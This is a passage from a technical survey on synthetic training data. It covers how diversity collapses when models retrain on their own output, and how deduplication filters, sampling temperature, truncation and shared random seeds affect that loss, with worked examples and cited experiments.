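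Even counting the items in each category can miss a loss of diversity. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator for six rounds on real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories, adding random noise to some of the generated ones. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had made some other items look like bags and made real bags less typical. Each round included new real images, so a run that lost typical bags could regain them later. Similarly, a text dataset could keep the same number of tax questions while odd questions that merely mention tax replaced ordinary ones.

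### Early stage or separate process

Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare events, which makes narrowing an early stage by definition. They define late collapse as convergence to a distribution with little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Drift can produce both if it continues long enough. The unfiltered loop of Guo, Wu and Yiu also fits this order, because irregular verbs were already declining in round 3, when COGS accuracy was still rising.

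*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) studies diffusion models, which generate images from noise. The entropy of the training data fell over the rounds, and the models increasingly copied their training images instead of creating new ones. Selecting training data with higher entropy slowed this change and improved image quality.

Other evidence suggests that narrowing can be a separate process. Olmo 3's responses narrowed during ordinary post-training, without repeated training on its own output, while its accuracy rose. Selection and sharpening also have a different end point from late collapse. They lead to the highest-rated or most likely responses, which may be perfectly good. The regression example shows that error can also rise without narrowing.

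Not all narrowing is therefore an early stage of collapse, though that description fits unfiltered loops fairly well. With an accurate filter, a model may end up repetitive but correct. Song and colleagues used an imperfect checker, and their models settled on some wrong answers.

The order in which diversity and quality fall cannot show whether narrowing causes the decline in quality, because drift or poor training text could cause both at different speeds. Researchers could test this better by running two loops with the same starting model, number of examples and error rate in the training data. In one loop, they would choose examples so that every kind kept its original share, and in the other they would let the shares change. If quality fell more slowly in the balanced loop, narrowing would be part of the decline, but if it fell equally fast in both, narrowing would not be the cause.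 Running both loops with and without a filter would show whether the result depends on filtering.

Existing experiments change quality and variety together. In *No Model Required* (2026), a model wrote 80 documents per round and trained on 40 of them. By round 6, choosing documents with less predictable wording had produced 42% more variety in three-word phrases than choosing at random. But highly predictable documents are often repetitive and poor, so this selection probably also improved the quality of the training text. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated words to force variety, and perplexity doubled. The penalty also pushed the model towards less suitable words, so the result is only weak evidence that collapse can happen even when variety is preserved.

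## Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from generated data

Most of the filters discussed so far narrow the data because they accept some kinds of text more often than others. A novelty filter is meant to keep the data varied by rejecting any new item that is too similar to one already kept. This prevents a model that keeps writing the same request from filling the dataset with it. It is hard to decide what counts as too similar, and every common measure rejects some items that are meaningfully different and accepts some that are near-duplicates.

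### ROUGE-L and the Self-Instruct rule

Self-Instruct compares instructions with ROUGE-L, a score first used to evaluate summaries. It is based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. If this list has L words, the new text has m words and the old text has n, then

precision = L/m and recall = L/n.

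ROUGE-L is their F-score, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2L/(m + n).

Wang and colleagues used the score in a simple algorithm:

1. Start with a pool that contains the seed tasks.
2. Compute the ROUGE-L score of a new instruction against every instruction in the pool.
3. If all the scores are below 0.7, add the instruction to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with the next instruction.

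"Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a story about the sea" have six words each and share five, so they score 10/12, or 0.83. The rule keeps whichever came first and rejects the other, although writing a poem and writing a story are different tasks. "Summarize this article in one sentence" and "Give a one-line summary of the text below" ask for nearly the same thing, but the rule keeps both because they share only the word "one" (counting "one-line" as two words) and score 2/15, or 0.13.

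Longer instructions can differ in more words and still be rejected as near-duplicates. The average instruction in Self-Instruct has about 16 words. Two instructions of that length that share 12 words in order have a similarity score of 0.75, so the rule rejects one of them even if the other four words change the task completely.

The result also depends on the order of the instructions. Suppose the model writes three requests: a poem about the sea, a story about the sea and a story about the moon, all in the wording above. The sea story scores 0.83 against each of the other two, which score only 0.67 against each other. If the sea story comes first, it blocks both of the others and the pool gains one instruction. If the poem comes first, it blocks the sea story but not the moon story, and the pool gains two.

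The number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Comparing every pair of the 52,445 instructions that Wang and colleagues kept takes about 1.4 billion comparisons, and the rejected instructions add more.

After all this, the pool was still somewhat repetitive. Wang and colleagues identified each instruction's main verb and that verb's object, such as "write" and "essay". Instructions that paired one of the 20 most common verbs with one of that verb's four most common objects made up 14% of the pool.

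Developers still use the rule. *SeRL* (2025), a method in which a model writes new problems for its own reinforcement learning, applies the same 0.7 limit to each new instruction during training. It also filters by difficulty, as R-Zero does.

### A looser limit with balanced batches

The 0.7 limit discards much of what the model writes. *SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that Self-Instruct has to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, and that the proportion it keeps falls as the pool grows. That proportion would fall even if the model's output stayed equally varied, because each new instruction has to differ from more old ones, so the decline doesn't prove that the output is becoming less varied.

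Kim and colleagues raised the limit to 0.85, which discards about 20% of the generated instructions instead of about half. To offset the extra repetition, they balanced the batches, the small groups of examples a model processes between weight updates. With a batch size of 16, their program reduces each instruction to four numbers and groups the instructions by whether each number is positive or negative. This gives 2⁴ = 16 clusters, and each batch takes one instruction from every cluster.

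The program also updates the seed tasks during training. Each task's score is the share of the instructions generated from it that pass the filter. If 21 of its first 25 instructions pass, its score is 0.84. If four of the next five pass, the score becomes 25/30, or 0.83. The program replaces low-scoring seed tasks with generated instructions from the batches that required the largest changes to the weights.

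The method needed 36% fewer calls to the generating model to produce 10,000 kept instructions. Kim and colleagues also report 5.2% higher accuracy than Self-Instruct, but the average score over four benchmarks rose only from 46.1 to 46.9. The 5.2% matches the average of the four relative gains. Most of it comes from one benchmark, where the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 4.6% to 5.4%.

In that experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions and Llama-3-8B trained on them. In a second version, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B wrote the instructions, which is closer to self-generated data. Both methods scored lower, but the difference between them grew, with Self-Instruct averaging 43.3 and the new method 45.4.

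These comparisons change the limit, the batches and the seed tasks together, so they cannot show which change helped. Balancing the batches cannot make a dataset more varied. If the model trains on every example once, balancing only changes the order of the examples.

### Faster comparisons

MinHash avoids comparing every pair of texts in full. A program splits each text into small pieces, such as words or short character sequences. The overlap between two texts is the number of distinct pieces they share, divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function turns each piece into a number, and the program records the smallest number for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their overlap, so the fraction of matches across many hash functions is a good estimate of the overlap. The program can then compare only texts that share several of these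 numbers.

The limits vary widely. *MegaScience* (2025), a set of science questions, uses 0.6 on words, and *NaturalReasoning* (2025), a collection of generated reasoning questions, uses 0.55. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses 0.85 by default, on sequences of three characters. These numbers are not comparable, as the poem and the story about the sea show. In the middle row of the table, each word counts as a piece.

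| Measure | Score for the pair | Limit in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.7 (Wang and colleagues) | One rejected |
| Overlap of words | 0.71 | 0.6 (*MegaScience*), 0.55 (*NaturalReasoning*) | One rejected |
| Overlap of three-character sequences | 0.58 | 0.85 (*CuratorKIT*) | Both kept |

All three measures would still miss the two requests for a summary. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) gives a similar example of two differently worded advertisements for sports shoes. To catch such pairs, developers compare embeddings and remove items whose cosine similarity to another item exceeds a limit.

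SemDeDup is a common way to remove near-duplicates from large collections. It clusters the embeddings and compares only items in the same cluster. With 100 clusters of equal size, the 1.4 billion comparisons for Self-Instruct would fall to about 14 million, but SemDeDup would miss duplicates in different clusters.

*FairDeDup* (2024) describes how SemDeDup removes duplicates within a cluster. The program sorts the items by their distance from the cluster's centre, farthest first, and drops any item that is too similar to an earlier one, even if the earlier one was itself dropped. If the three requests about the sea and the moon were sorted in the order poem, sea story, moon story, and the similarities were the same, SemDeDup would keep only the poem, because the sea story would be too close to the poem and the moon story too close to the sea story. Self-Instruct, given the requests in that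 order, would also keep the moon story.

FairDeDup, a deduplication method for images with captions, keeps the near-duplicate that best matches whichever concept has the fewest examples so far. A text pipeline could do the same with topics, so that removing duplicates would not also remove the few examples of a rare topic.

In *Fine-T2I*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates on a much larger scale. A Llama 3 model wrote 44.8 million prompts for image generators from combinations of category, style, length and structure. Checking every pair would take about a quadrillion comparisons, so Ma and colleagues divided the prompts into 128 groups, removed duplicates within each group, and then made a second pass across groups. With a similarity limit of 0.8, 5.6 million prompts remained, or 12%.

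They chose embeddings over MinHash because their prompts often shared a sentence pattern but differed in one important detail. Filtering by word overlap would have removed many of these, just as ROUGE-L removes the sea story. Filtering by embeddings can also remove distinct prompts when changing one detail barely changes the embedding, so the 88% they removed may include some.

A loop with several rounds also needs a record of earlier rounds. R-Zero's penalty covered only the current batch, so old templates could return later. CuratorKIT saves its embeddings to disk and checks new items against everything it accepted in earlier runs.

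### How to set the limit

Some developers choose the limit to get a dataset of the size they want. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024), a study of image collections, adjusted it by hand until 63% of one collection and 80% of another remained. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but a limit chosen this way does little to show whether two items are duplicates.

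*Eye of Judgement* (2025), which describes a Russian-language benchmark, bases its similarity limits partly on human writing. The limit for each task type is the 95th percentile of similarity among all pairs of expert-written instructions of that type. Limits are separate because requests for poems, for example, may naturally resemble each other more than requests for code.

However, a limit based on pairs is very strict in a large pool. If 5% of human-written pairs exceed it, an instruction compared with 50 others would have a 92% chance of exceeding it at least once, assuming the comparisons are independent. Real comparisons are not independent, so the true chance is probably lower, but the 95th percentile of each instruction's similarity to its closest neighbour would still be a better limit. In *Eye of Judgement*, a language model also checks whether instructions are duplicates, which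 may prevent some false matches.

A similarity limit that suits prompts may not suit answers. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that two answers to the same query can express different ideas and still have a similarity above 0.8. A filter that used the same embedding model and a limit of 0.8 would treat many distinct answers as duplicates. A developer who wants several answers to each prompt should set a separate limit for answers.

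It is also unclear how much removing near-duplicates improves the trained model. For one large language model, removing the most similar 10% to 20% of examples from the synthetic fine-tuning data did not harm the model's core abilities. Removing them saves training time, but this result does not show that it improves the model.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, compared recipes for reasoning data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 31,600 examples from each. In code, mathematics and science, removing only exact duplicates, or no duplicates at all, worked better than removing near-duplicates. They also got better results from the one or two best sources of questions than from a mixture of 8 or 16.

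In these experiments, sampling up to 16 answers per question from a stronger model was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. Repeated questions may do little harm when each comes with a new line of reasoning. This result may not carry over to self-generated data, because a model that writes its own answers may repeat its reasoning too.

### Paraphrases and model size

Whether two texts are duplicates may also depend on the model being trained. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), Kazdan, Levi and colleagues measured this with gradients. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. If two texts have the same gradient, the model learns the same thing from both.

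One experiment compared the gradients of 1,000 educational web pages with those of altered versions of each page. Some versions had 5% of their characters replaced or 5% of their words deleted, some had every other letter capitalised, and some were translations into Chinese, French or German. In small models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages. In larger and more capable models, the gradients of the altered versions were consistently closer to the original's than those of unrelated pages were.

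The paper's theory also covers paraphrases, but its experiment used translations and light edits. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that larger models respond more to meaning and less to surface form, but only indirect evidence that they treat paraphrases more like exact copies.

Kazdan and colleagues derive a formula for how much repetition costs. Suppose a dataset has n texts that express K equally common meanings. Let ρ be the share of the variation in gradients that comes from meaning rather than wording. The dataset is then worth about as much as

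n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent texts. If the meanings are not equally common, K is their effective number of order 2.

A dataset of 7,000 problems might contain only seven distinct problems, each worded a thousand ways. If the correlation ρ between wordings of the same problem is 0.01, the dataset is equivalent to about 636 independent texts. If ρ is 0.5, it is equivalent to 14. These values of ρ are illustrative, but they show how a dataset that seems varied enough for a small model could be far too repetitive for a large one.

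As a collection grows, its documents may start to resemble each other sooner if the text is synthetic. Kazdan and colleagues drew samples of increasing size from 190 million web pages and measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour. This similarity grew steadily with sample size at first, then much faster beyond a certain size. In a fully synthetic collection of 44 million documents, the faster growth began at about a tenth of the sample size at which it began for web pages.

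They also trained models on limited pools of pages, so the same pages came up repeatedly. The smallest models did about as well as with unlimited pages, while larger ones did increasingly worse. However, the largest model had only 344 million parameters, and the repeats were exact copies, which Kazdan and colleagues describe as a worst case. Nobody seems to have tested whether fine-tuning a larger model requires a stricter similarity limit.

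### Filters that score one document at a time

A novelty filter compares documents with each other, so it can miss repetition within a single document. *No Model Required* introduces a filter for that problem. For each position i in a text, it finds Λᵢ, the length of the shortest run of words starting there that has not occurred earlier in the text. If "plays a crucial role in the" has occurred before and the next word is new, Λᵢ is 7. If the word at position i has never occurred, Λᵢ is 1. For a text of n words,

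entropy rate = n · log₂ n / Σ Λᵢ.

Long repeated phrases increase the sum and lower the entropy rate. The calculation requires only the text and takes less than a hundredth of a second for 1,500 words.

The experiment ran for six rounds with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each round, the model wrote two long documents on each of 40 fixed topics, from four domains such as encyclopaedia articles and fiction. A filter chose 40 of the 80 documents for training, ten per domain, and the next round started from the trained model. This loop was run with five different filters. The first chose documents at random, and the second chose those with the highest entropy rate. The third used the model's own probabilities to choose those in which it was least certain of the next word. The fourth chose the documents that gzip compressed least, and the fifth chose those with the fewest repeated four-word phrases.

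The table compares the filters with random selection after six rounds:

| Filter | Different three-word phrases | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate | +42% | +30% |
| gzip compression | +17% | +17% |
| Model probabilities | +7%, not significant | +4%, not significant |
| Repeated four-word phrases | No significant change | No significant change |

The probability filter failed because the documents soon differed too little in average uncertainty. Before training, their average uncertainty varied widely, but mostly by topic. After one round, the standard deviation had fallen from 2.17 to 0.13, so choosing the most uncertain documents was almost the same as choosing at random.

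The entropy-rate filter slowed the loss of diversity but did not stop it. By round 6, the entropy rate had fallen to 0.79 bits per word with random selection and 1.43 with the filter. In a 1,500-word text, the average run before something new appears is about 13 words at the first rate and 7 at the second. Of the 80 documents that the untrained model had written, the 40 with the highest entropy rates averaged 3.98 bits per word, which corresponds to an average run of fewer than 3 words.

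The filter did not protect the model's abilities. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell from 73% to about 65% in the random, entropy-rate and probability loops. A language model rated the coherence of the final documents at 2.35 out of 5 for the entropy-rate loop and 2.20 for the random loop, a difference that chance could explain. So the extra variety was probably not just nonsense, but none of the loops produced very coherent text.

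Each round trained on only 40 documents, and each filter was tested in only one loop with this model. The 80 final documents from a loop all come from the same trained model, so they are less independent than the reported significance levels assume. Repeating the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same ranking by entropy rate, which makes the result more credible.

The filter needs long texts (the study discarded any with fewer than 1,500 words), so it cannot score 16-word instructions. Because it scores each text separately, it would also accept a thousand copies of one varied essay. The paper recommends removing near-duplicates before filtering. Since the experiment kept topics fixed, it cannot show any effect on topic diversity.

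### Selecting against an incomplete reference

Novelty filters reject items close to the kept data, whereas many quality filters keep items close to a set of trusted examples. If those examples cover only some topics, the quality filter discards good text about other topics. Qiao, Du and colleagues prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) that, in a simple model, such filtering eventually removes all variety, even if the developer keeps all earlier data.

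One mathematical model represents the data as a bell curve. Each round fits a curve to all the data so far, draws new samples from it, and adds those nearest to a fixed target, which represents trusted examples. Accumulating data without this selection preserves variety well, and with 100 samples per round the average variance never falls below about 98% of its starting value. Selection causes the variance to fall to zero.

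The case in which the target sits at the centre of the curve shows why. Suppose the filter keeps the nearest quarter of the samples. The middle quarter of a bell curve has only about 3.3% of the curve's variance, so the new data have 96.7% less variance than the data so far. In round t, the new data make up 1/(t + 1) of the total, so the variance is multiplied by

1 − 0.967/(t + 1).

After ten rounds, 10% of the original variance remains, and after a hundred rounds about 1%. The variance shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.967). Qiao and colleagues prove this kind of power law for the general case. Old data slow the loss because they make up most of the total, but every round adds more data from the middle of the distribution. If each round replaced the old data, only 3.3% of the variance would remain after one round.

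Generating more samples does not help, because the loss here comes from selection and larger samples reduce only drift. When Qiao and colleagues raised the number of samples per round from 100 to 500 in simulations with selection, the variance fell just as fast. The same happened with data that formed several clusters or contained more extreme values than a bell curve, although the proof does not cover those cases.

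Results with real data are more mixed. In one experiment, ten parties each held a different, uneven part of an image collection, and the filters used these parts as references. On CIFAR-10, three existing filters all chose less diverse images than random selection did, with diversity scores of 0.35 to 0.47 compared with 0.48. On a collection of faces, the same filters beat random selection, perhaps because even an uneven sample of faces shows what most faces have in common. Combining the ten references without sharing the original images raised the CIFAR-10 score to 0.57 or 0.58.

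Qiao and colleagues also ran a small test on text. They repeatedly fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to summarise news, keeping generated summaries that had high ROUGE scores against a reference set of technology articles. From the early rounds onward, the resulting models did worse on other topics than models trained on randomly chosen summaries.

A novelty filter cannot repair this loss because it can only select from the items it receives. Suppose a model writes 100 different requests about tax and 900 different requests about cooking, but writes each cooking request 11 times, for 10,000 requests in total. A perfect filter leaves 1,000 requests and raises the share about tax from 1% to 10%. But if the model wrote nothing about leases, the filtered set contains nothing about leases. Generating more text may not help much, because if the model writes about leases once in 100,000 requests, a batch of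 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing any.

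## Sampling settings and prompting methods that change variety

Developers also try to make the model write more varied text, so that a filter has more to choose from. They can change the sampling settings, which control how a program draws each word from the model's probabilities, or change the prompt. Changing the settings takes less effort, but a setting that barely affects one batch of text can have a large effect when a model trains on its own output for several rounds.

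### Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p

Suppose a model has to continue "The walkers stopped at the" and considers five words: river (50%), lake (25%), pub (15%), bridge (7%) and quarry (3%). Four common settings change these probabilities before the draw:

- Temperature T replaces each probability pᵢ with pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T), which is the earlier formula rewritten for probabilities instead of raw scores.
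- Top-k keeps the k most probable words.
- Top-p keeps just enough of the most probable words to reach a total of p.
- Min-p keeps every word with pᵢ ≥ m · p_max, where p_max is the probability of the most likely word and m is a fraction such as 0.1.

The last three methods are forms of truncation. After dropping words, they divide each remaining probability by the total of those that remain.

| Setting | River | Lake | Pub | Bridge | Quarry | Effective number (order 2) |
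|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% | 2.9 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73% | 18% | 7% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 1.7 |
| Temperature 2 | 35% | 25% | 19% | 13% | 9% | 4.1 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 67% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 56% | 28% | 17% | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 52% | 26% | 15% | 7% | 0 | 2.8 |

The truncation methods differ most when the model spreads probability over many words. If 20 words are equally likely, at these settings top-k keeps 2, top-p keeps 16 and min-p keeps all 20. Temperature also affects how many words top-p keeps. At temperature 2 the probabilities are more even, so top-p with p = 0.8 keeps four of the five words instead of three.

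No truncation method is clearly the best. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) compared these three and two others on mathematics problems, plotting accuracy against the variety of the correct answers. All five followed much the same curve, so a given increase in variety reduced accuracy by about the same amount with each method.

A low temperature mainly reduces within-prompt diversity. Srivastava examined the next-word probabilities of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at 200 places in four books. At a temperature of 0.1, the order-2 effective number of next words was about 1.1 at a typical place, so sampling would nearly always give the same word. The effective number was about 50 when all the places were pooled, because different passages call for different words. Varied prompts can therefore keep a dataset varied even at a low temperature.

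### Why low temperature and truncation compound

If the next model learns the altered probabilities exactly, the same settings alter them again in the next round. With temperature T in every round, the probabilities after t rounds are proportional to p^(1/Tᵗ). At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of "river" rises from 50% to 74% after two rounds and to 86% after three.

Truncation alone can stop removing words before only one is left. In the example, top-p with p = 0.8 drops bridge and quarry in the first round. River and lake then make up 83% of the remaining probability, so the second round drops pub. After that, river has 67%, which is below 80%, so top-p keeps both river and lake in every later round.

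Together, the lower temperature and top-p leave only one word after two rounds. In the first round, the lower temperature gives river and lake more than 80% between them, so top-p drops the other three words. In the second, it pushes river just above 80%, and top-p drops lake. A higher temperature in later rounds can't bring the lost words back, because their probability is zero and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A real network would lose words more slowly, for the same reasons that it resists drift.

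Srivastava's experiments confirm that truncation does harm over many rounds. For each of ten combinations of model, language and training method, Srivastava trained models for nine rounds on text sampled either with p = 0.8 or without truncation. In all ten, the models trained on truncated text had less varied word use, whichever order of effective number Srivastava used. Their perplexity on real text rose 2.5-fold to 48-fold, compared with at most 4.7-fold without truncation.

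### Nine rounds of GPT-2 at different temperatures

Srivastava's main experiment varied the temperature used to generate the training data. In each of nine rounds, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 continued passages from English books and then trained on its continuations. Srivastava ran each setting five times. To make the models comparable, Srivastava measured all of them with the same sampler, at a temperature of 1 with p = 0.95.

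The table shows how the effective number of words, converted from Srivastava's entropies, changed over the nine rounds without truncation. A value of 0.5 means the number halved. The last column gives the change in perplexity on Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, which was not among the training books.

| Training temperature | Order 0 (vocabulary) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
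| 0.7 | × 0.05 | × 0.10 | × 0.35 | × 0.66 | × 11.6 |
| 0.9 | × 0.13 | × 0.21 | × 0.54 | × 0.85 | × 7.8 |
| 1.0 | × 0.57 | × 1.06 | × 1.9 | × 1.9 | × 3.8 |
| 1.1 | × 1.8 | × 8.8 | × 29 | × 18 | × 8.1 |
| 1.5 | × 3.5 | × 29 | × 152 | × 165 | × 110 |

As temperature rises, each diversity measure changes from a loss to a gain at a different point. Order infinity, which depends only on the most common word, changes at about 0.93, order 2 at 0.96, order 1 at 1.00 and order 0 at 1.04. A temperature of 1 is between the lowest and highest of these, which is why GPT-2's vocabulary shrank while its word use became more even.

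Most of that evenness comes from function words. At a temperature of 1, "the" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from the count, all four measures fell. The gain at order 2 may reflect a loss of grammar rather than richer language. Word counts cannot show which happened, but perplexity did get worse.

Random drift probably explains part of the pattern. If a model were a simple table of word frequencies and had unlimited samples, every order above 0 would change direction at a temperature of exactly 1, and the vocabulary would never shrink. With finite samples, drift removes rare words, so maintaining the vocabulary requires a higher temperature. In a simulation with 13,000 draws per round, order infinity also changed direction first and order 0 last. Srivastava does not claim that drift fully explains the neural network's behaviour.

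The turning points also vary between models, so a developer can't assume that a temperature of 1 is neutral. They ranged from 0.98 to 1.06 for a German GPT-2, and from 0.88 to 0.96 for the English model with a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning.

Srivastava warns that no single measure reliably tracks quality, and several results support this. With p = 0.6, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.18 reduced the diversity loss at order 2, but perplexity rose to 37.3 times its starting value, compared with 11.6 times at the lower temperature. Without truncation at a temperature of 1, the share of distinct two- and three-word phrases hardly changed while perplexity nearly quadrupled. Conversely, when GPT-2 trained on human text, its vocabulary shrank and its word use evened out, as they had when it trained on its own text, but perplexity improved by 40%.

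The unit of counting can even determine whether diversity appears to rise or fall. At a temperature of 1.1, the share of Chinese characters in a Chinese model's output fell from 85% to 2%. Order-2 diversity rose about twelvefold when counted by the model's own tokens, but fell when counted by characters.

### The same random draws in every round

Researchers often fix the random seed so that others can repeat an experiment. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that doing so can destroy variety when a model trains on its own output. The problem arises in vLLM, a program that runs language models on many requests at once.

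To choose a word, vLLM draws a random number q for every word in the vocabulary and picks the word with the largest p/q, where p is the word's probability. The random numbers come from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so each word is picked with probability p. But if a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same random numbers at the same position, and a word with a very small q tends to be picked in many unrelated texts. In one batch of 800 texts, the word "in" appeared at the same position in 262 of them, when about 5 would have been normal.

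A word with probability p and random number x wins with a probability of

exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

If "pub" has a probability of 15% and draws 0.1, it is chosen 57% of the time. Averaged over all possible draws, it is still chosen 15% of the time, so each request is a fair sample on its own and testing requests one at a time would not reveal the problem.

Reusing the seed in the next round creates a feedback loop. If the model learns the new share exactly and the draw for pub is 0.1 again, pub's share goes from 57% to 93% and then to 99%. With a new draw in each round, the share could rise or fall, and the average change would be zero.

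Liu and Han tested this with eight base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the texts, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. For two of the models, the researchers compared four ways of setting the seed. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were different, before training and after three rounds:

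| Seed rule | Same draws for all requests? | Same draws in every round? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed throughout | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| New shared seed each round | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| Separate seed per request, reused each round | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Separate seed per request and round | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

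The rapid loss occurred only when the random draws were both shared and repeated. The meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts from the original StableLM-2-1.6B, then in 16, then in 577, and finally in all 800. Seven of the eight models ended with scores between 0.045 and 0.38 with one seed throughout, but stayed at 0.98 or above with separate seeds.

Switching the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B to separate seeds did not fully repair it. Its score recovered to 0.82, but 46% of its texts still contained the phrase. Even with a new shared seed each round, a single phrase had reached 15% of texts from one model and 30% from another by the eighth round.

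Three of the eight models became incoherent even with separate seeds, but their diversity scores stayed high. Granite-3.3-2B went from jumbled words to strings of brackets and punctuation. By the third round, 93% of its texts contained a long run of symbols, yet 99.6% of its four-word sequences were distinct. Perplexity and an embedding-based measure both detected the change.

At a temperature of 0.7, reusing the seed made no difference, perhaps because fewer words had moderate probabilities, where a lucky draw could determine which word was chosen. However, StableLM-2-1.6B slowly lost variety whether or not the seed was reused. With separate seeds, its score fell from 0.991 to 0.916 in six rounds, whereas at a temperature of 1 it was still 0.999 after five. This agrees with the calculation that the effect of a low temperature compounds over rounds.

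These results cast doubt on earlier reports that models fell into repeated phrases within a few rounds, if the researchers sampled in this way. Liu and Han checked one published pipeline from *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). Its script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one seed. In the data released for one round of Gemma-2-27B, three quarters of the entries were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each, and the model was trained on those copies in the next round. This check does not show how much of the paper's results came from the repeated draws.

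A shared random seed does not explain all diversity loss. The generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library draws independently for each request in a batch. Srivastava used that library and changed the draws every round, but GPT-2 still lost words. The slow narrowing that Guo and colleagues observed could also come from ordinary drift. A sudden collapse more strongly suggests a shared seed, especially if answers to unrelated prompts begin with the same words. When five of Liu and Han's models used a shared seed, 6% to 9% of texts had the same first three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% with separate seeds. Computing each seed from the round and request numbers avoids the problem and keeps the experiment repeatable.

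### Temperature tests that trained a model on the results

Several researchers have trained models on text written at different temperatures. In *Domain-Specific Data Synthesis for LLMs via Minimal Sufficient Representation Learning*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write programming problems and solutions at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, then trained the base version on each set. The trained models solved between 15.5% and 17.3% of test problems in one attempt, with no clear trend across temperatures. The share solved within ten attempts rose from 24.6% at 0.2 to 29.9% at 0.8, and was 29.3% at 1.0.

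Other tests found no consistent effect. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 1,000 training examples at each of three temperatures and then trained the same model on them:

| Temperature | Questions about Wikipedia | Questions about medical abstracts | Predicting program output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 75% | 22.9% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 72% | 20.6% |
| 1.0 | 49% | 72% | 20.1% |

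The first two columns come from only 100 test questions each, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

*Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (2023) reports that temperatures below 1 never seemed to help and that tuning the sampling settings brought only modest gains. In *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025), a study of scoring open-ended answers, models trained on low-temperature data improved more steadily at first but overfitted sooner. The best result came at a temperature of 0.5, though its advantage over training without synthetic data was probably not statistically significant.

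All of these tests used a single round, so they cannot show whether losses in variety compound. A temperature of 0.5 may be harmless when generating one dataset but still narrow a model's output if the process is repeated.

A high temperature also makes errors more likely at positions where only one word is right. Suppose a mathematical solution has 20 such positions, and at each one the model assigns a probability of 99% to the right word and 1% to a wrong one. The chance of getting all 20 right is 82% at a temperature of 1, 15% at 2, and 99.8% at 0.5. A developer with a reliable checker could get as many correct solutions at 2 as at 1 by generating about five and a half times as many, but without a checker, the errors would go into the training data.

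Troshin and colleagues found positions in real solutions where choosing a plausible but less likely word can lead to a wrong answer. In a problem about sports gear, the model's most likely next number, 20, led to the correct total of 115, while another plausible number, 30, led to 105. They trained a small classifier to recognise these positions from the model's internal state, then took the most probable word there and sampled normally elsewhere. On three mathematics benchmarks, this gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than min-p, especially at higher temperatures. They did not train a model on the resulting solutions.

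*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) compares temperature sampling with making small changes to a model's internal representation of an example. For facts about famous people, the second method was about 20 percentage points more accurate, according to a judging model. Chytas and Singh also used Llama 3.1 8B to expand sets of 100 real examples and trained small models on the results. On yes-or-no questions, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 69% with their method, 64% with temperature sampling and 63% with no synthetic data. Changing internal representations is therefore another way to get varied examples, but it requires access to the model's internal states.

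### Asking for several different items

Changing how a model is prompted can also change the variety of its output. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for school mathematics problems and measured the average cosine similarity between them, where a lower value means more variety. Separate requests gave 0.427. Showing the model its earlier problems and asking for a different one lowered this to 0.398, and asking for several problems in one response lowered it to 0.347. Choosing new random examples for each prompt raised it to 0.463.

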